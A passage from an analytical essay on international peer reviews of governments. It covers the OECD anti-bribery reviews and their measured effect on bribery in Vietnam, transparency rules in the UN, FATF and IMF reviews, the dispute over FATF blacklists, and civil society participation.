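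The Working Group's 2007 review of Portugal contained both precise and vague advice. The cable on Scoop reports that the group told Portugal to disallow undocumented, confidential expenses and to be "more proactive" in detecting, investigating and prosecuting foreign bribery. Examiners can easily check whether a government has changed its rules to disallow an expense. It is much harder to judge whether a police force has become proactive enough, so the government and its reviewers can disagree about it indefinitely.

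A recommendation to "consider" a measure requires even less. If the Working Group had asked Portugal to consider disallowing these expenses, officials could have held a meeting, decided to keep allowing them and truthfully reported that they had carried out the recommendation. Such wording may be fair where the standard does not require the measure, but it gives reviewers almost nothing to check.

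However, precise recommendations tend to be about laws and paperwork, like the one on New Zealand's export credit guidance, because these are easiest to specify. Reviewers can also be precise about conduct. In Australia's case, they could have asked the police to re-examine the 27 referrals that had not led to prosecutions and to report on each by a set date.

### Bribes at registration in Vietnam

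Better enforcement of a law is only a means of reducing bribery. Jensen and Malesky tested whether Phase 3, which focused on enforcement, reduced bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam. They used an annual survey of these companies, with 10,064 responses from 2010 to 2016.

Companies have good reason to lie about bribes, especially those from convention countries, because their own governments might prosecute them. The survey therefore included a list experiment, a method that lets people report illegal behaviour without revealing whether they did it themselves. Managers saw a list of things companies do to speed up their registration in Vietnam, and reported how many they had done but not which. A randomly chosen group saw only three harmless items: following the procedures on a website, hiring a local consultancy or law firm, and looking for a partner that was already registered. The other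 group saw the same items plus a fourth, paying an "informal charge", a common euphemism for a bribe.

Suppose 100 companies see the short list and report 160 activities in total, an average of 1.60. Another 100 see the long list and report 185, an average of 1.85. Since chance decided which list each company saw, both groups should have done the harmless things about equally often. The extra 25 activities must therefore be bribes, which means that about 25 per cent of the companies paid one. In general:

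share of companies that paid = average on the long list − average on the short list

Nobody can tell which companies these were. A manager who answers "two" may have used the website and hired a lawyer, or used the website and paid a bribe. Only an answer of "four" would reveal that a company had paid a bribe, and most companies answered one or two. The actual averages were 1.882 and 1.629, so about 25 per cent of companies had paid a bribe to register.

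The survey also asked companies directly about bribery. Among companies from convention countries, the share refusing to answer this question rose from about 26 to 33 per cent after Phase 3 began, while refusals of the list question did not rise. A researcher who relied on the direct question could have mistaken these refusals for honest conduct.

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that registered before 2010 with those that registered later. They left out companies that entered Vietnam before 2005 because their managers might not remember the details.

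| Company's home country | Paid a bribe, registered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, registered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the convention | 30% | About 22% | Down 8 points |
| Outside it | 21% | Nearly 27% | Up 6 points |

These changes add up to a relative fall of about 14 percentage points. Jensen and Malesky's preferred estimate, which adjusts for survey year, industry and company characteristics, is 19.3 points. In that calculation, bribery by companies from convention countries fell by only about five points, while bribery by the other companies rose by 14.4. The other 14 points of the estimate are an estimate of how much bribery by companies from convention countries would have risen without Phase 3.

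Wealthy democracies were more likely to join the convention, so Jensen and Malesky repeated the comparison with four rich Asian economies: Japan and South Korea, which belong to the convention, and Taiwan and Singapore, which do not. Taiwan's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to bribery, because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations. The relative fall was again about 21 points. In a version that controlled for national income, population and democracy, the estimated fall was 15.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jensen and Malesky give this estimate little weight because those factors overlap heavily with membership.

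Bribery fell mainly among companies whose home governments had investigated or punished at least one overseas briber in the previous year. Their bribery fell by 22.5 points relative to companies from outside the convention, and by about eight points in absolute terms. Companies from convention countries with no enforcement bribed about as often as before. Jensen and Malesky conclude that concern for reputation stopped these companies from joining the general rise, while only a real risk of punishment made companies bribe less. That is plausible, but the estimates for the two groups are imprecise, so the true difference could be small.

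The survey also asked about commissions paid to officials to win government contracts, which are arguably closer to what the convention was meant to stop. The results are unclear. About 19 per cent of companies that competed for contracts had paid such a commission, and companies from convention countries were less likely to have done so. But this difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the question covered only the previous year, so there was no way to compare behaviour before and after Phase 3.

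### What else changed in 2010

Jensen and Malesky credit Phase 3 with moving the reviews from the text of laws to conduct, partly by introducing site visits. But OECD documents show that site visits predate Phase 3. The OECD's *Procedure for Self- And Mutual Evaluation of Implementation of the Convention* (1999) discussed the terms of reference for visits in Phase 2, whose stated purpose included assessing how countries applied their laws in practice. According to the OECD, Phase 3 shortened the visits from about a week to three days. The introduction of site visits therefore cannot explain a change that began in 2010.

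Phase 3 focused more sharply on enforcement, and governments knew from a published timetable when they would be reviewed. But other things changed at about the same time. In November 2009 the OECD adopted a recommendation urging governments to combat small "facilitation payments", which speed up routine services. A bribe to hurry a business registration is very similar, so the recommendation may have affected the behaviour that the survey measured. Britain passed its Bribery Act in April 2010, two months before the scheduled start of the Phase 3 reviews, so any credit peer review deserves for that law belongs to earlier rounds. In the Vietnamese data, the share of British companies paying bribes fell from 45 to 24 per cent.

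Prosecutors were also becoming more active. New investigations by convention countries rose from 80 in the four years before Phase 3 to 150 in the four years after, mostly because of a handful of countries. The reviews may have encouraged this, but the United States had its own reasons for prosecuting bribery and also pursued foreign companies. A Japanese company might have stopped paying bribes because it feared American prosecutors rather than a critical report on Japan. Some Taiwanese companies would have faced the same risk, though, so fear of American prosecutors is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

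The timing of the comparison makes these explanations harder to separate. Jensen and Malesky counted every convention country as affected from January 2010, even though New Zealand, for example, had no Phase 3 visit until 2013. They reasoned that companies would react as soon as the timetable was public. They may be right, but their estimate could also include the effect of anything else that changed for companies from convention countries in 2010.

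Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, dealt with this by using the date each country entered Phase 3. They compiled 1,445 alleged cases of companies bribing foreign officials between 2000 and 2019, and compared the records of 195 countries and territories. They counted only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, so that the countries that prosecute most actively would not look the most corrupt.

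The gap between reviewed countries and the rest did not change noticeably before Phase 3, then widened over several years. Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its companies had about one fewer case a year relative to companies from other countries. Because the average before entry was only 0.74 cases a year, and cases cannot fall below zero, part of the gap must come from an increase among companies from other countries. When Crippa and colleagues repeated the analysis with the dates of Phase 2, they found no clear effect.

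The different start dates make it less likely that a single event in 2010 explains the result. The null result for Phase 2 also suggests that sending examiners to a country for a week is not enough to reduce bribery by its companies. However, a country that gets better at catching its own companies will be the first to uncover more of their cases, and those cases then drop out of the count, so recorded bribery could fall even if companies paid just as many bribes.

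### When competitors take over the bribes

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for the rise in bribery among companies from outside the convention. Suppose a contract is worth $1 million in profit before any bribe, and a company that pays a $300,000 bribe has a one-in-four chance of winning it because several rivals are also paying. The expected profit is only $250,000, so the bribe is not worth paying. If the convention makes some of those rivals stop, the chance may rise to one in two. The expected profit is then $500,000, and the bribe is worth paying.

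In the Vietnam study, Jensen and Malesky attribute the rise in bribery among outsiders to growing corruption after the country joined the World Trade Organization. If the convention itself caused part of that rise, the 19.3-point figure overstates how much bribery Phase 3 prevented.

Crippa and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing foreign markets. Where companies from reviewed countries faced little competition from unreviewed ones, their recorded bribery fell by about as much as the average for unreviewed countries, and the researchers saw no reason for competitors in these markets to bribe more. Where competition was strongest, the gap between the two groups grew almost three times as much. They attribute the additional gap to competitors, whose extra bribes in these markets would be nearly double the number that reviewed companies gave up. That calculation assumes that reviewed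 companies cut back equally in every market, which they may not have done. If it is roughly right, a review can succeed with every member country and still increase bribery in some markets.

Companies from convention countries can also pay intermediaries to bribe for them. Chapman and colleagues found evidence of this in Vietnam. The list experiment could not detect such payments, because hiring a local consultancy was one of its harmless items. Some of the measured fall in direct bribes may therefore reflect companies switching to bribery through intermediaries.

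Both problems are reasons for a review to cover the main competitors and examine payments through intermediaries. China, India and Indonesia are the only G20 countries that neither belong to the Working Group nor participate in its work, according to an OECD presentation. If they joined, fewer companies could profit from others' restraint, although membership would achieve little if their governments did not enforce the law.

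### Why many states still do not prosecute

Many existing members do not enforce it either. Compliance Week reported that 14 of the 38 members had punished someone for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings by December 2011. By 2018, 23 of 44 had completed a foreign bribery case. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but they suggest some progress during Phase 3. But Denler calculates that the United States and Germany brought almost three-quarters of the criminal cases in the convention's first two decades. In 2020 Transparency International rated only four countries as active enforcers (the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Israel), down from seven in 2018, and found limited or no enforcement in 34. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026) describes enforcement up to the end of 2024 as "steady,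 but uneven".

People who take part in the reviews value them but doubt that the reviews can make an unwilling government prosecute. Seventy-four delegates and secretariat officials from the OECD bribery reviews answered Jongen's 2015 survey, a response rate of 38.5 per cent. Of those who answered the relevant question, 84 per cent agreed that without the Working Group it would be difficult to find out what other countries were doing. Ninety per cent of the delegates felt under pressure to act on its recommendations.

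In 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020, Jongen heard why this pressure often fails to produce prosecutions. Delegates feel it personally, but colleagues in ministries that send nobody to Paris may hardly notice it. Cross-border investigations are slow and expensive, and governments short of money tend to focus on crimes that their own voters can see. One delegate concluded that "it is all about political will." Some delegates blamed a lack of staff, but staffing is partly a political choice too.

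Jongen's 2021 study relies on officials' perceptions, and she did not ask the politicians who supposedly lacked the will to act. But it is consistent with the finding from Vietnam that bribery fell mainly among companies whose governments enforced the law. It also suggests how a review that seems to have failed can still matter. Germany stepped up enforcement after a corruption scandal at the engineering company Siemens, and Britain passed its Bribery Act after a scandal of its own. When politicians suddenly want to act, examiners may already have identified the gaps in the law and recommended how to close them.

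Political will can also disappear. In February 2025 President Trump froze enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, calling it a "disaster" in practice. The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping* (2026) reports critics' argument that the law handicaps American companies while foreign rivals win business. The United States had pushed for the convention in the 1990s partly because its companies were making the same complaint.

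## What is published and what stays confidential

When a government does not want to prosecute, outsiders can press it to do so only if they know what the reviewers found. But a prosecutor explaining to foreign examiners why her office dropped a case may say much less if a journalist will later read her answer. The designers of a review therefore have to decide how much to publish, and they can decide separately for the evidence reviewers collect, the member states' discussion of the country, the final report, and any rating or list that reduces the report to a verdict.

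| Review | Evidence | Discussion | Report | Rating or list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPR | The government's own report is public | Webcast | Public | None |
| OECD bribery reviews | Mostly confidential | Closed | Public in full | No overall rating, but public marks for each recommendation at follow-up |
| UN corruption reviews | Confidential, though a state may publish its own questionnaire | Members do not discuss individual countries | Summary public, full text only if the state agrees | Rules forbid any ranking |
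| FATF | Mostly confidential | Closed | Public in full | Public ratings, and lists of countries with serious weaknesses |

These reviews differ both in how open their discussions are and in whether they publish a verdict, so a single scale from secret to open would be misleading. Anyone can watch a UPR session, but it ends without a verdict. FATF discusses countries in private, then publishes the harshest verdicts of any of these reviews. In other fields, peer reviews of nuclear operators keep even the report confidential, while aviation audits have gradually become more open.

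Unlike most anti-corruption reviews, the UN's let the government under review decide whether to publish the full report. *Future-proofing UNCAC reviews through transparency and civil society* (2025), an article from U4, a corruption research centre in Norway, points out that the OECD bribery reviews, the UPR and the African Peer Review Mechanism all require full publication. These reviews often also involve a press release or a presentation of the report to parliament.

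### Publication at the government's discretion

The United Nations (2009) rules for corruption reviews call for a process that is both "transparent" and "non-intrusive", but they mostly favour the government under review where those aims conflict. Reviewers must keep everything they learn confidential, and the full report "shall remain confidential", although the rules encourage each state to exercise its "sovereign right" to publish all or part of it. Another government may ask to see the report but must also keep it confidential.

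Everyone else gets a summary, which the reviewed government has to approve. A full report has 80 to 300 pages and a summary has 7 to 12, according to *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*, a guide from the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups that campaigns on the convention. A journalist can learn from a summary that a country's protection of whistleblowers has gaps, but it has little room for the details she would need to write a story about them.

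Member states do not see much more than the public when they meet. They base their discussions on thematic reports, in which the secretariat combines findings from many countries. By June 2026, for example, it had analysed 131 country reports and found that 85 states had received recommendations on involving the public in fighting corruption, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026). Such a count shows delegates how common a problem is, but gives them no occasion to ask a particular government why it has not fixed the problem. The confidentiality rules therefore weaken peer pressure as well as public pressure.

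In December 2025 the members agreed on how the next phase of reviews will work, with the first ones due in 2027, and kept publication voluntary. The UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM* reports that the resolution encourages governments to publish their full reports and invites them to have the secretariat announce the summary in a press release. It does not mention publishing the questionnaires in which governments assess themselves.

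Many governments publish more than they have to. By December 2025, 49 of the 83 countries known to have completed their second review (59 per cent) had published the full report, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC at a glance, three years later* (2025). Only 14 had published their questionnaire. Other recent estimates put the share publishing full reports at 62 per cent (U4) and 70 per cent (the UNCAC Coalition's *Annual UNCAC NGO briefing*).

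All these figures depend on which reviews count as complete. The secretariat had finalised 131 summaries by June 2026, while the coalition had counted 83 completed reviews six months earlier. Some of the difference must be new work, but the two counts probably also define completion differently. If the coalition missed reviews because the governments had published nothing, the true share is lower than 59 per cent.

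Even by the lowest estimate, dozens of states publish their reports voluntarily, which weakens the argument that states would refuse to take part in a review that published its reports. It does not refute the argument, because the states that would refuse are presumably among those that publish nothing. Voluntary publication is also likely to put the least pressure on the countries that need it most, because governments have more reason to withhold embarrassing reports.

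Promises to publish have had mixed results. According to U4, more than 60 countries have joined a British-led initiative whose members commit to publishing their reports. The coalition has its own pledge, which also covers consulting civil society groups. In 2025, the coalition rated four of the pledge's 42 signatories as fully compliant and 19 as mostly compliant, though many of the others had not finished their reviews.

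Campaigners have also requested documents under national freedom of information laws in 46 countries. Authorities in 15 of those countries never answered, while five countries released everything they had. In Spain, a court ruled that there was no reason to keep the government's questionnaire confidential and that releasing it was in the public interest, but by December 2025 the government had not complied. Campaigners have obtained 27 documents since 2023. These are useful for local activists, but requesting documents is slower than having a rule that requires their publication.

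### Pressure and learning

The UPR and the UN corruption reviews are both run under the UN and have nearly the same members, but they have very different rules on openness. In *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed*, Carraro and Jongen (2018) compared how transparency affects the two reviews' authority in the eyes of participants, using an online survey and 43 interviews with people involved.

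Participants thought that openness increased the pressure on states, as supporters of publication would expect, but made it harder for states to learn from one another. A plausible reason is that officials who admit a failure in public have to defend it at home, so they describe a success instead, and the other delegates learn nothing from it.

Carraro and Jongen also found that transparency did not seem to ensure equal treatment. This is more surprising, because a common argument for open sessions is that states will be embarrassed to go easy on their friends while others are watching. But states make their UPR recommendations in public, and Terman and Voeten still found that they favoured their strategic partners. A government may even want an audience when it praises an ally. Publicity does make the favouritism much easier for researchers to detect.

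These results are based on perceptions, and the two reviews differ in more than openness. UPR speakers have only a short time each, while experts in the UN corruption reviews exchange questions with the government over months or years. An expert would probably learn more from the longer exchange even if both were webcast, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in learning is due to webcasting.

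At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), staff rather than other governments review each member's economy, usually once a year, and report to a board that represents the members. The IMF publishes most of these reports. In a 2013 evaluation of the IMF's role as an adviser, its Independent Evaluation Office found that some officials were reluctant to discuss sensitive matters with staff because they worried about disclosure. The office recommended reducing unnecessary fears about disclosure rather than ending publication.

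A finance minister has unusually good reason to fear publicity, since a candid remark about a weak bank could start a run on it. Few remarks about bribery laws could do as much damage, but an official who discusses an open investigation with examiners faces a similar problem, because publicity could warn the suspect. In both cases the evidence needs protection, but reviewers can often still publish their conclusions.

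### FATF's lists of poor performers

The strongest form of publication is a list that names the countries with the worst results. FATF's members were slow to adopt such a list. In 1991 they could not even agree on a list of countries with good controls. In 2000 and 2001 they named 23 places they considered uncooperative, but by 2006 they had removed all of them. They then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the IMF objected to it.

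Under the current system, which dates from 2010, FATF uses its reviews to decide which countries have serious weaknesses and names them in two public statements. One, known as the grey list, covers countries that have made a high-level political commitment to fix their problems, and FATF monitors them more closely. The other, usually called the blacklist, covers the more serious cases. FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against a blacklisted country, such as restricting financial transactions, but by 2021 it had done so only against Iran and North Korea.

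For most listed countries, FATF publishes a name and asks for no sanction. Julia Morse, a political scientist, argued in 2019 that banks and investors punish listed countries instead. They treat a listed country as risky and move money out or invest less. Local banks lose business and press their government to reform. Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement". She later found that industry groups and policymakers in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

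Morse tested the first step with quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt securities. She compared each country's liabilities in quarters when it was on a list with those in other quarters between 2010 and 2015. After adjusting for general trends and economic conditions, listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent. This is a large effect compared with the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the median country's liabilities fell by 10 per cent.

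Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran the analysis and found that it depended on a small part of the data. Morse had collected information on 47 listed countries, but her model also needed seven economic figures, such as inflation and growth, for each country and quarter. The software dropped any quarter in which one was missing, which left only ten listed countries.

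Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the seven economic figures from the model but kept the same small sample. The result hardly changed, which suggested that the figures were unnecessary. They could then bring back the countries dropped from the sample, and most of the effect disappeared. Later they tried filling in the missing figures with statistical estimates.

| Version of the analysis | Listed countries | Observations | Estimated change in bank liabilities | Distinguishable from zero? |
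|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 10 | 656 | Down 14% | Yes |
| Same sample, no economic figures | 10 | 656 | Down 14% | Yes |
| All available countries, no economic figures | 47 | 2,680 | Down 3% | No |
| Missing figures filled in | 37 | 2,500 | Up 5% | No |

A further problem is that countries join the lists at different times. Standard methods then use some countries that are already listed as a comparison for newly listed ones, which can distort the estimate. In later work, Case-Ruchala and Nance extended the data to cover 2000 to 2020 and used a newer method that avoids this. It groups countries by when they were listed and compares each group only with countries that were never listed:

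effect of listing = weighted average, over all listing dates, of (change among countries listed on that date − change among countries never listed)

Case-Ruchala and Nance found no statistically significant effect on bank liabilities, foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid. But most of the groups were tiny, so the estimates are very imprecise. In the quarterly data, the best estimate for bank liabilities was a fall of about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent. Morse's 14 per cent fall is well inside that range. Under the new method, the data therefore neither establish a market effect nor rule one out. The simpler comparison of all 47 countries is evidence against a fall as large as 14 per cent, but it uses the method that Case-Ruchala and Nance themselves criticise.

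Both sides also have to work with the countries that FATF listed. A country that depends heavily on foreign banks has a strong reason to reform before FATF lists it. If many such countries do, the listed countries will tend to be those with less to lose, and the measured damage will understate what the others feared. Listing could also make payments slower and more expensive without reducing the total amount of money that crosses the border.

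Case-Ruchala and Nance found another reason to doubt the market effect when they interviewed people who had worked in banking, government and the companies that check banks' clients. They learned that FATF's lists are one small input among many. A compliance officer interviewed by other researchers had 35 pages of names of lists, with twelve lists on each page. An association of large global banks has a 107-question questionnaire for assessing the risk of dealing with another bank. Nine questions refer to FATF, but none are about its lists. Seven interviews, mostly about Western institutions, cannot establish how banks everywhere behave, but they make it less plausible that listing a country would, on its own, cause a large outflow of money.

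Governments still pay attention to the lists. Officials in several countries have said that they changed their rules to avoid being listed, and one compared the prospect to "a gun to the head". Morse also found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF requires, a result that Case-Ruchala and Nance did not re-examine. They accept that the lists influence governments, but argue that this influence comes mainly from governments' belief that listing will hurt their economies. Governments could also fear the United States or the European Union rather than the market, or dislike appearing on a list with Iran.

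The dispute leaves a fairly good case that naming poor performers can change laws, but a much weaker one that it changes conduct. Research on sub-Saharan Africa found governments projecting compliance to FATF while doing little about illicit money, a practice known as mock compliance. The dispute also makes it risky to copy the lists into other fields. FATF's verdicts concern banks, and governments can easily imagine banks reacting to them. A list of countries that neglect foreign bribery might have less effect, because few investors would lose money by ignoring it.

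A published list of the worst performers also adds something to a published report, even if it contains no new information, because it is much harder to find anything favourable in it. FATF had already released the reviews that led to the listings, so an attentive bank could have known about the weaknesses. But a minister can easily quote the favourable parts of a 100-page report, as New Zealand's justice minister did with the country's anti-corruption ranking in 2013.

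### Partial openness

Openness seems to strengthen pressure but hinder learning, so several reviews open some parts of the process and close others. The most common compromise is a closed discussion followed by a public report, as in the OECD bribery reviews. Delegates can speak frankly in the plenary, and the public still learns what they decided.

Jongen's 2015 survey gives this compromise some support. Participants rated the OECD bribery reviews well above the UN corruption reviews on public pressure, but about the same on learning. If publishing reports seriously harmed learning, the OECD reviews should have scored lower on it. So the harm Carraro and Jongen found in the UPR may come from holding the discussion in public rather than from publishing its outcome. But this is only an inference from averages, and the two corruption reviews differ in many other ways.

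A review can also delay publication. New Zealand's minister responded to the OECD's 2013 report within a week of its adoption. A short, fixed interval gives a government time to prepare an answer while the findings are still current. In the UN corruption reviews, the delays are long and unplanned. Under the rules, a review should take about six months, but the UNCAC Coalition found that no country in the second round had finished in that time. The average was 5.3 years, and Bolivia and Honduras took nine. By then a government can reasonably object that the report describes laws it has since changed, which gives it another reason not to publish.

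Governments must agree to the text, which contributes to the delay. According to the UNCAC Coalition, 17 summaries were still waiting for approval in June 2026, and the secretariat named slow approval of summaries and reports as one of the main causes of late reviews. A government that dislikes the findings can therefore postpone even the summary, which it is obliged to make public. Letting the secretariat publish the summary without approval after a deadline would prevent this, but it would conflict with the UN rule that the reviewed state must agree to the text.

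Redaction protects sensitive details without hiding the whole report, but its effect depends on who decides what to remove and on what grounds. The IMF lets countries ask it to delete material that could move markets or would reveal an unannounced policy, but not criticism that is merely embarrassing. The United Nations rules set no such limits, and a government may publish any part of its report. It could therefore release the chapter on the strengths of its laws and withhold the one on its failure to use them, which would leave readers worse informed than if they had seen neither.

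Reviewers could apply the IMF's approach to corruption by removing the names of suspects and details of open investigations. They would usually lose little, because a finding that prosecutors dropped four cases without giving a reason does not depend on who the suspects were. But in a small country with one large exporter, readers might guess the name anyway.

The last compromise is to publish every report unless the government objects. Under the UN corruption rules, by contrast, a report stays confidential until the government decides to publish it, so a ministry can keep it secret by doing nothing. The IMF expects its members to agree to publication, and most do, though they may refuse. The rule may not be the only reason they agree, because IMF members also have to borrow from investors, who may assume the worst about a country that withholds its report. Reports on anti-corruption law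 have no comparable group of readers.

Publication by default works best if outsiders can tell when a government has objected. If 50 countries are known to have finished their reviews and only 48 reports appear, the two missing reports draw attention to the governments that withheld them. In the UN corruption reviews, a missing report could mean that the government is withholding it, that the reviewers have not finished or that officials have not yet posted it. The UNCAC Coalition, which has tracked the reviews for years, could not establish the status of 13 of them. An official register of finished reports, including those that governments have withheld, would let readers tell a late review from a suppressed one without revealing what the reports contain.

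## Input from civil society and other outsiders

By the time a report is published, it is too late for outsiders to correct the reviewers' conclusions. A journalist who knows why the police dropped a bribery case, for example, has to reach the reviewers before they write the report. Most reviews let outsiders contribute in some way, but they differ in who decides whether a particular person may do so and in how easily the government can prevent the contribution from having any effect.

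The most detailed comparison of the rules is the UNCAC Coalition's *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism to increase transparency, inclusiveness and follow-up* (2022). It compares the UN corruption reviews with four other anti-corruption reviews and the Open Government Partnership, a voluntary scheme in which governments make commitments on transparency. It concludes that the UN reviews fall short, as expected from a coalition that campaigns for more access for groups like its own members. But the paper links to each body's own procedures, so readers can check its description of the rules. The coalition's later paper, *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2025), makes the same comparison between the UN corruption reviews and the UPR.

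| Review | Written evidence | Meeting the review team | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American corruption reviews (MESICIC) | Groups answer the government's questionnaire, and their answers are public | A standard part of the visit | Groups can present their evidence at a meeting beforehand |
| UPR | The UN human rights office compiles groups' reports | No visit | Groups can speak in the full Human Rights Council, but not when states question the government |
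| OECD bribery reviews | The OECD usually invites it, and publishes it if the country agrees | The government decides whom to invite | Closed |
| FATF | Groups can send it up to two months before the visit | Assessors meet non-profit groups | Closed |
| UN corruption reviews | The government decides whether to allow it | The government decides whether to invite anyone | Closed |

### Answering the government's questionnaire

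In the Inter-American reviews, the government fills in a questionnaire about its laws and what it has done since earlier recommendations. Civil society groups can answer the same questions, and the organisation publishes both sets of answers. Suppose a government reports that it has set up a hotline for whistleblowers, but a trade union says nobody answers it. The examiners then know to ask about the hotline when they visit.

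The government cannot stop the union from answering, but governments influence the questions through a committee of experts they appoint, which chooses the parts of the convention each round covers. A group with good evidence on another part may have to wait years for a round that covers it.

According to U4, up to 15 experts help compile the government's answers in the UN corruption reviews, but no rule requires any of them to come from outside the government. Ghana gave outsiders a much larger role in its first review under the African Peer Review Mechanism, in the mid-2000s. Four independent bodies, most of them research institutes, drafted the national report that a government would normally write about itself. However, the president had appointed the council that supervised them.

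### Shadow reports

Any group can send the UN human rights office a shadow report on a country before its UPR. The office compiles these reports into one of the main documents for the review, and the UNCAC Coalition notes that the material goes online ten weeks before the session. The reviewed government cannot veto the submission, compilation or publication of this material.

Only states can ask questions and make recommendations, so a group that has documented torture in prisons has to persuade some country's diplomats to raise it, often by suggesting the wording. Terman and Voeten's results suggest that choosing the country involves a trade-off, because friends of the government under review are more persuasive but also more lenient.

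FATF also accepts written evidence, but the UNCAC Coalition found that it does not tell groups whether or how the assessors used their submissions. A group cannot tell whether the assessors checked its evidence and rejected it or never read it. GRECO's reports at least state which groups the evaluators consulted and what written submissions they received.

### Meetings during the visit

In a meeting, examiners can ask follow-up questions and may hear things that a group would not put in writing. A meeting is also the easiest form of input for a government to make useless. In the OECD bribery reviews, the secretariat calls for groups that want to take part, but the government decides whether to invite them. In the UN corruption reviews, the government can decide to invite nobody.

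A government that wants to appear open can hold a meeting and choose who attends. The UN's web page on each country has recorded only whether the government involved other stakeholders, so a conversation with one friendly business association counts the same as a day with the country's fiercest critics. The UN has also often posted the dates of visits after they took place, as the UNCAC Coalition complains, so critics could not ask for an invitation in time.

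The Inter-American rules make it harder for a government to keep outside groups from meeting the examiners. The standard programme includes meetings with the groups that sent in written answers, and an annex to the report lists the meetings, their agendas and the organisations that came. If a government still manages to exclude a union that sent in answers, readers can see the union's submission and its absence from the list.

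### Speaking to the plenary

By the time a plenary meets, outsiders have few chances left to change the text. In the UPR, groups can make oral statements when the full Human Rights Council considers the outcome, but the other governments have made their recommendations by then. In the Inter-American reviews, groups can speak before the committee's plenary begins, while the experts can still amend the report. In the OECD and FATF, outsiders have to rely on a sympathetic delegate.

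The Open Government Partnership gives outsiders more influence than any of the other reviews discussed here. Civil society groups help write the commitments on which the partnership later assesses the government, a researcher in the country carries out the assessment, and the public can comment on the draft. This level of involvement may be easier to arrange in a voluntary scheme whose reviewers do not represent other states.

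### Using the report at home

The last route is open to groups without an invitation, because once a report is public they can quote it to journalists, members of parliament and judges for as long as the problem lasts. Groups shut out of a review can also publish their own parallel report. The UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC CoSP10*, a 2023 statement to the conference of the convention's member states, reports that groups in 15 countries finished parallel reports that year.

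### What states decided about the UN corruption reviews

The member states of the UN Convention against Corruption meet every two years, and non-governmental groups may attend as observers unless a state objects. In December 2023, a few states tried to keep out three groups, including Transparency International's Armenian branch. The other states overruled them in what the UNCAC Coalition calls the first vote of its kind. Transparency International reports that a record number of non-governmental representatives attended.

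The vote did not open the smaller meetings held between conferences, including those of the Implementation Review Group, which oversees the reviews. States have excluded outsiders from these meetings, although the coalition argues that the convention's rules of procedure allow them to attend.

States had a chance to change this when they planned the next phase of reviews. As U4 reported, only governments could join the negotiations. The resolution they adopted in Doha in December 2025 calls on reviewed states to involve civil society groups, for example during visits. It also encourages those states to let reviewers consider information from such groups, and invites them to include it in an annex to the report. The UNCAC Coalition welcomes the annex as a new way for civil society to contribute, but acknowledges that governments can still decide whether and how to involve these groups. The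 annex is also supposed to describe contact with groups that the government itself invited, so readers may learn nothing from it about the groups that were left out. The resolution does not mention observers at the review group.

Outsiders were still excluded from the official talks when states worked out the details in 2026. The UNCAC Coalition's *Finalizing the UNCAC IRM next phase key review documents* (2026) announces a coalition event in Vienna that August where governments and civil society groups could at least discuss the drafts. States then adopted the documents for the next phase by consensus on 6 November, at a special session that observers were entitled to attend. Huter's *Coalition Welcomes the Adoption of the Documents for the Next Phase* (2026) reports that the coalition was optimistic that this phase would be more inclusive. Under the Doha resolution, however, much will depend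 on which governments choose to let outsiders take part.

### Evidence that outside input helps

There is some indirect evidence that outside input makes reviews more accurate. GRECO and the OECD bribery reviews routinely consult outsiders on their visits, and respondents to Jongen's 2015 survey rated both as more accurate than the UN corruption reviews. This could be because outsiders correct what governments say about themselves, but GRECO and the OECD also discuss each country in a plenary, which could have the same effect. The evidence on fairness is weaker still, because the OECD reviews scored lower than the UN ones on freedom from political bias.

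Campaigners say that groups have also used reviews to win reforms. In its 2023 statement, the UNCAC Coalition told governments that recommendations from the parallel reports had influenced policy debates in several countries and been included in national anti-corruption strategies. This is plausible, but those governments may have been planning the same changes anyway. A convincing case would be one in which a government refused a change, a group campaigned on the reviewers' recommendation, and officials then gave way. Good examples are hard to find. Even New Zealand's company liability clause was a response to the OECD rather than to a domestic group. However, the political scientists Creamer and Simmons argue that regular reporting to UN committees works partly by mobilising domestic groups.

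The best comparative estimate concerns a complaints procedure rather than peer review. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, issues non-binding rulings on complaints from people who say their government has violated the main treaty on civil and political rights. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, studied 56 countries that allowed such complaints despite poor records on torture, killings and disappearances, and tested whether a country's record improved in years when the committee ruled against it.

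Human rights records improved slightly after a ruling. Filing a complaint made no detectable difference, so the improvement seems to depend on an official finding. It also appeared only where a third party, such as a human rights organisation, had represented the victim, which was the case in 62 per cent of the rulings. Schoner attributes this to these organisations publicising the ruling, which a victim acting alone usually cannot do. The improvement lasted in later years but did not grow.

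The result is fragile, however. It was no longer statistically significant when Schoner controlled for criticism from other organisations and compared each country only with itself over time, though those versions also had less data. The study found an effect only for represented victims, but this does not prove that the two groups differ, since the estimate for the others may be too imprecise to detect an effect. Some of the representatives were individual lawyers, who are less likely to run a publicity campaign. A ruling on one named victim is also very different from a peer review's list of recommendations on a country's whole record. The study makes it more plausible that outside groups add force to an official finding, but it does not measure what they add to a peer review.

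### Objections

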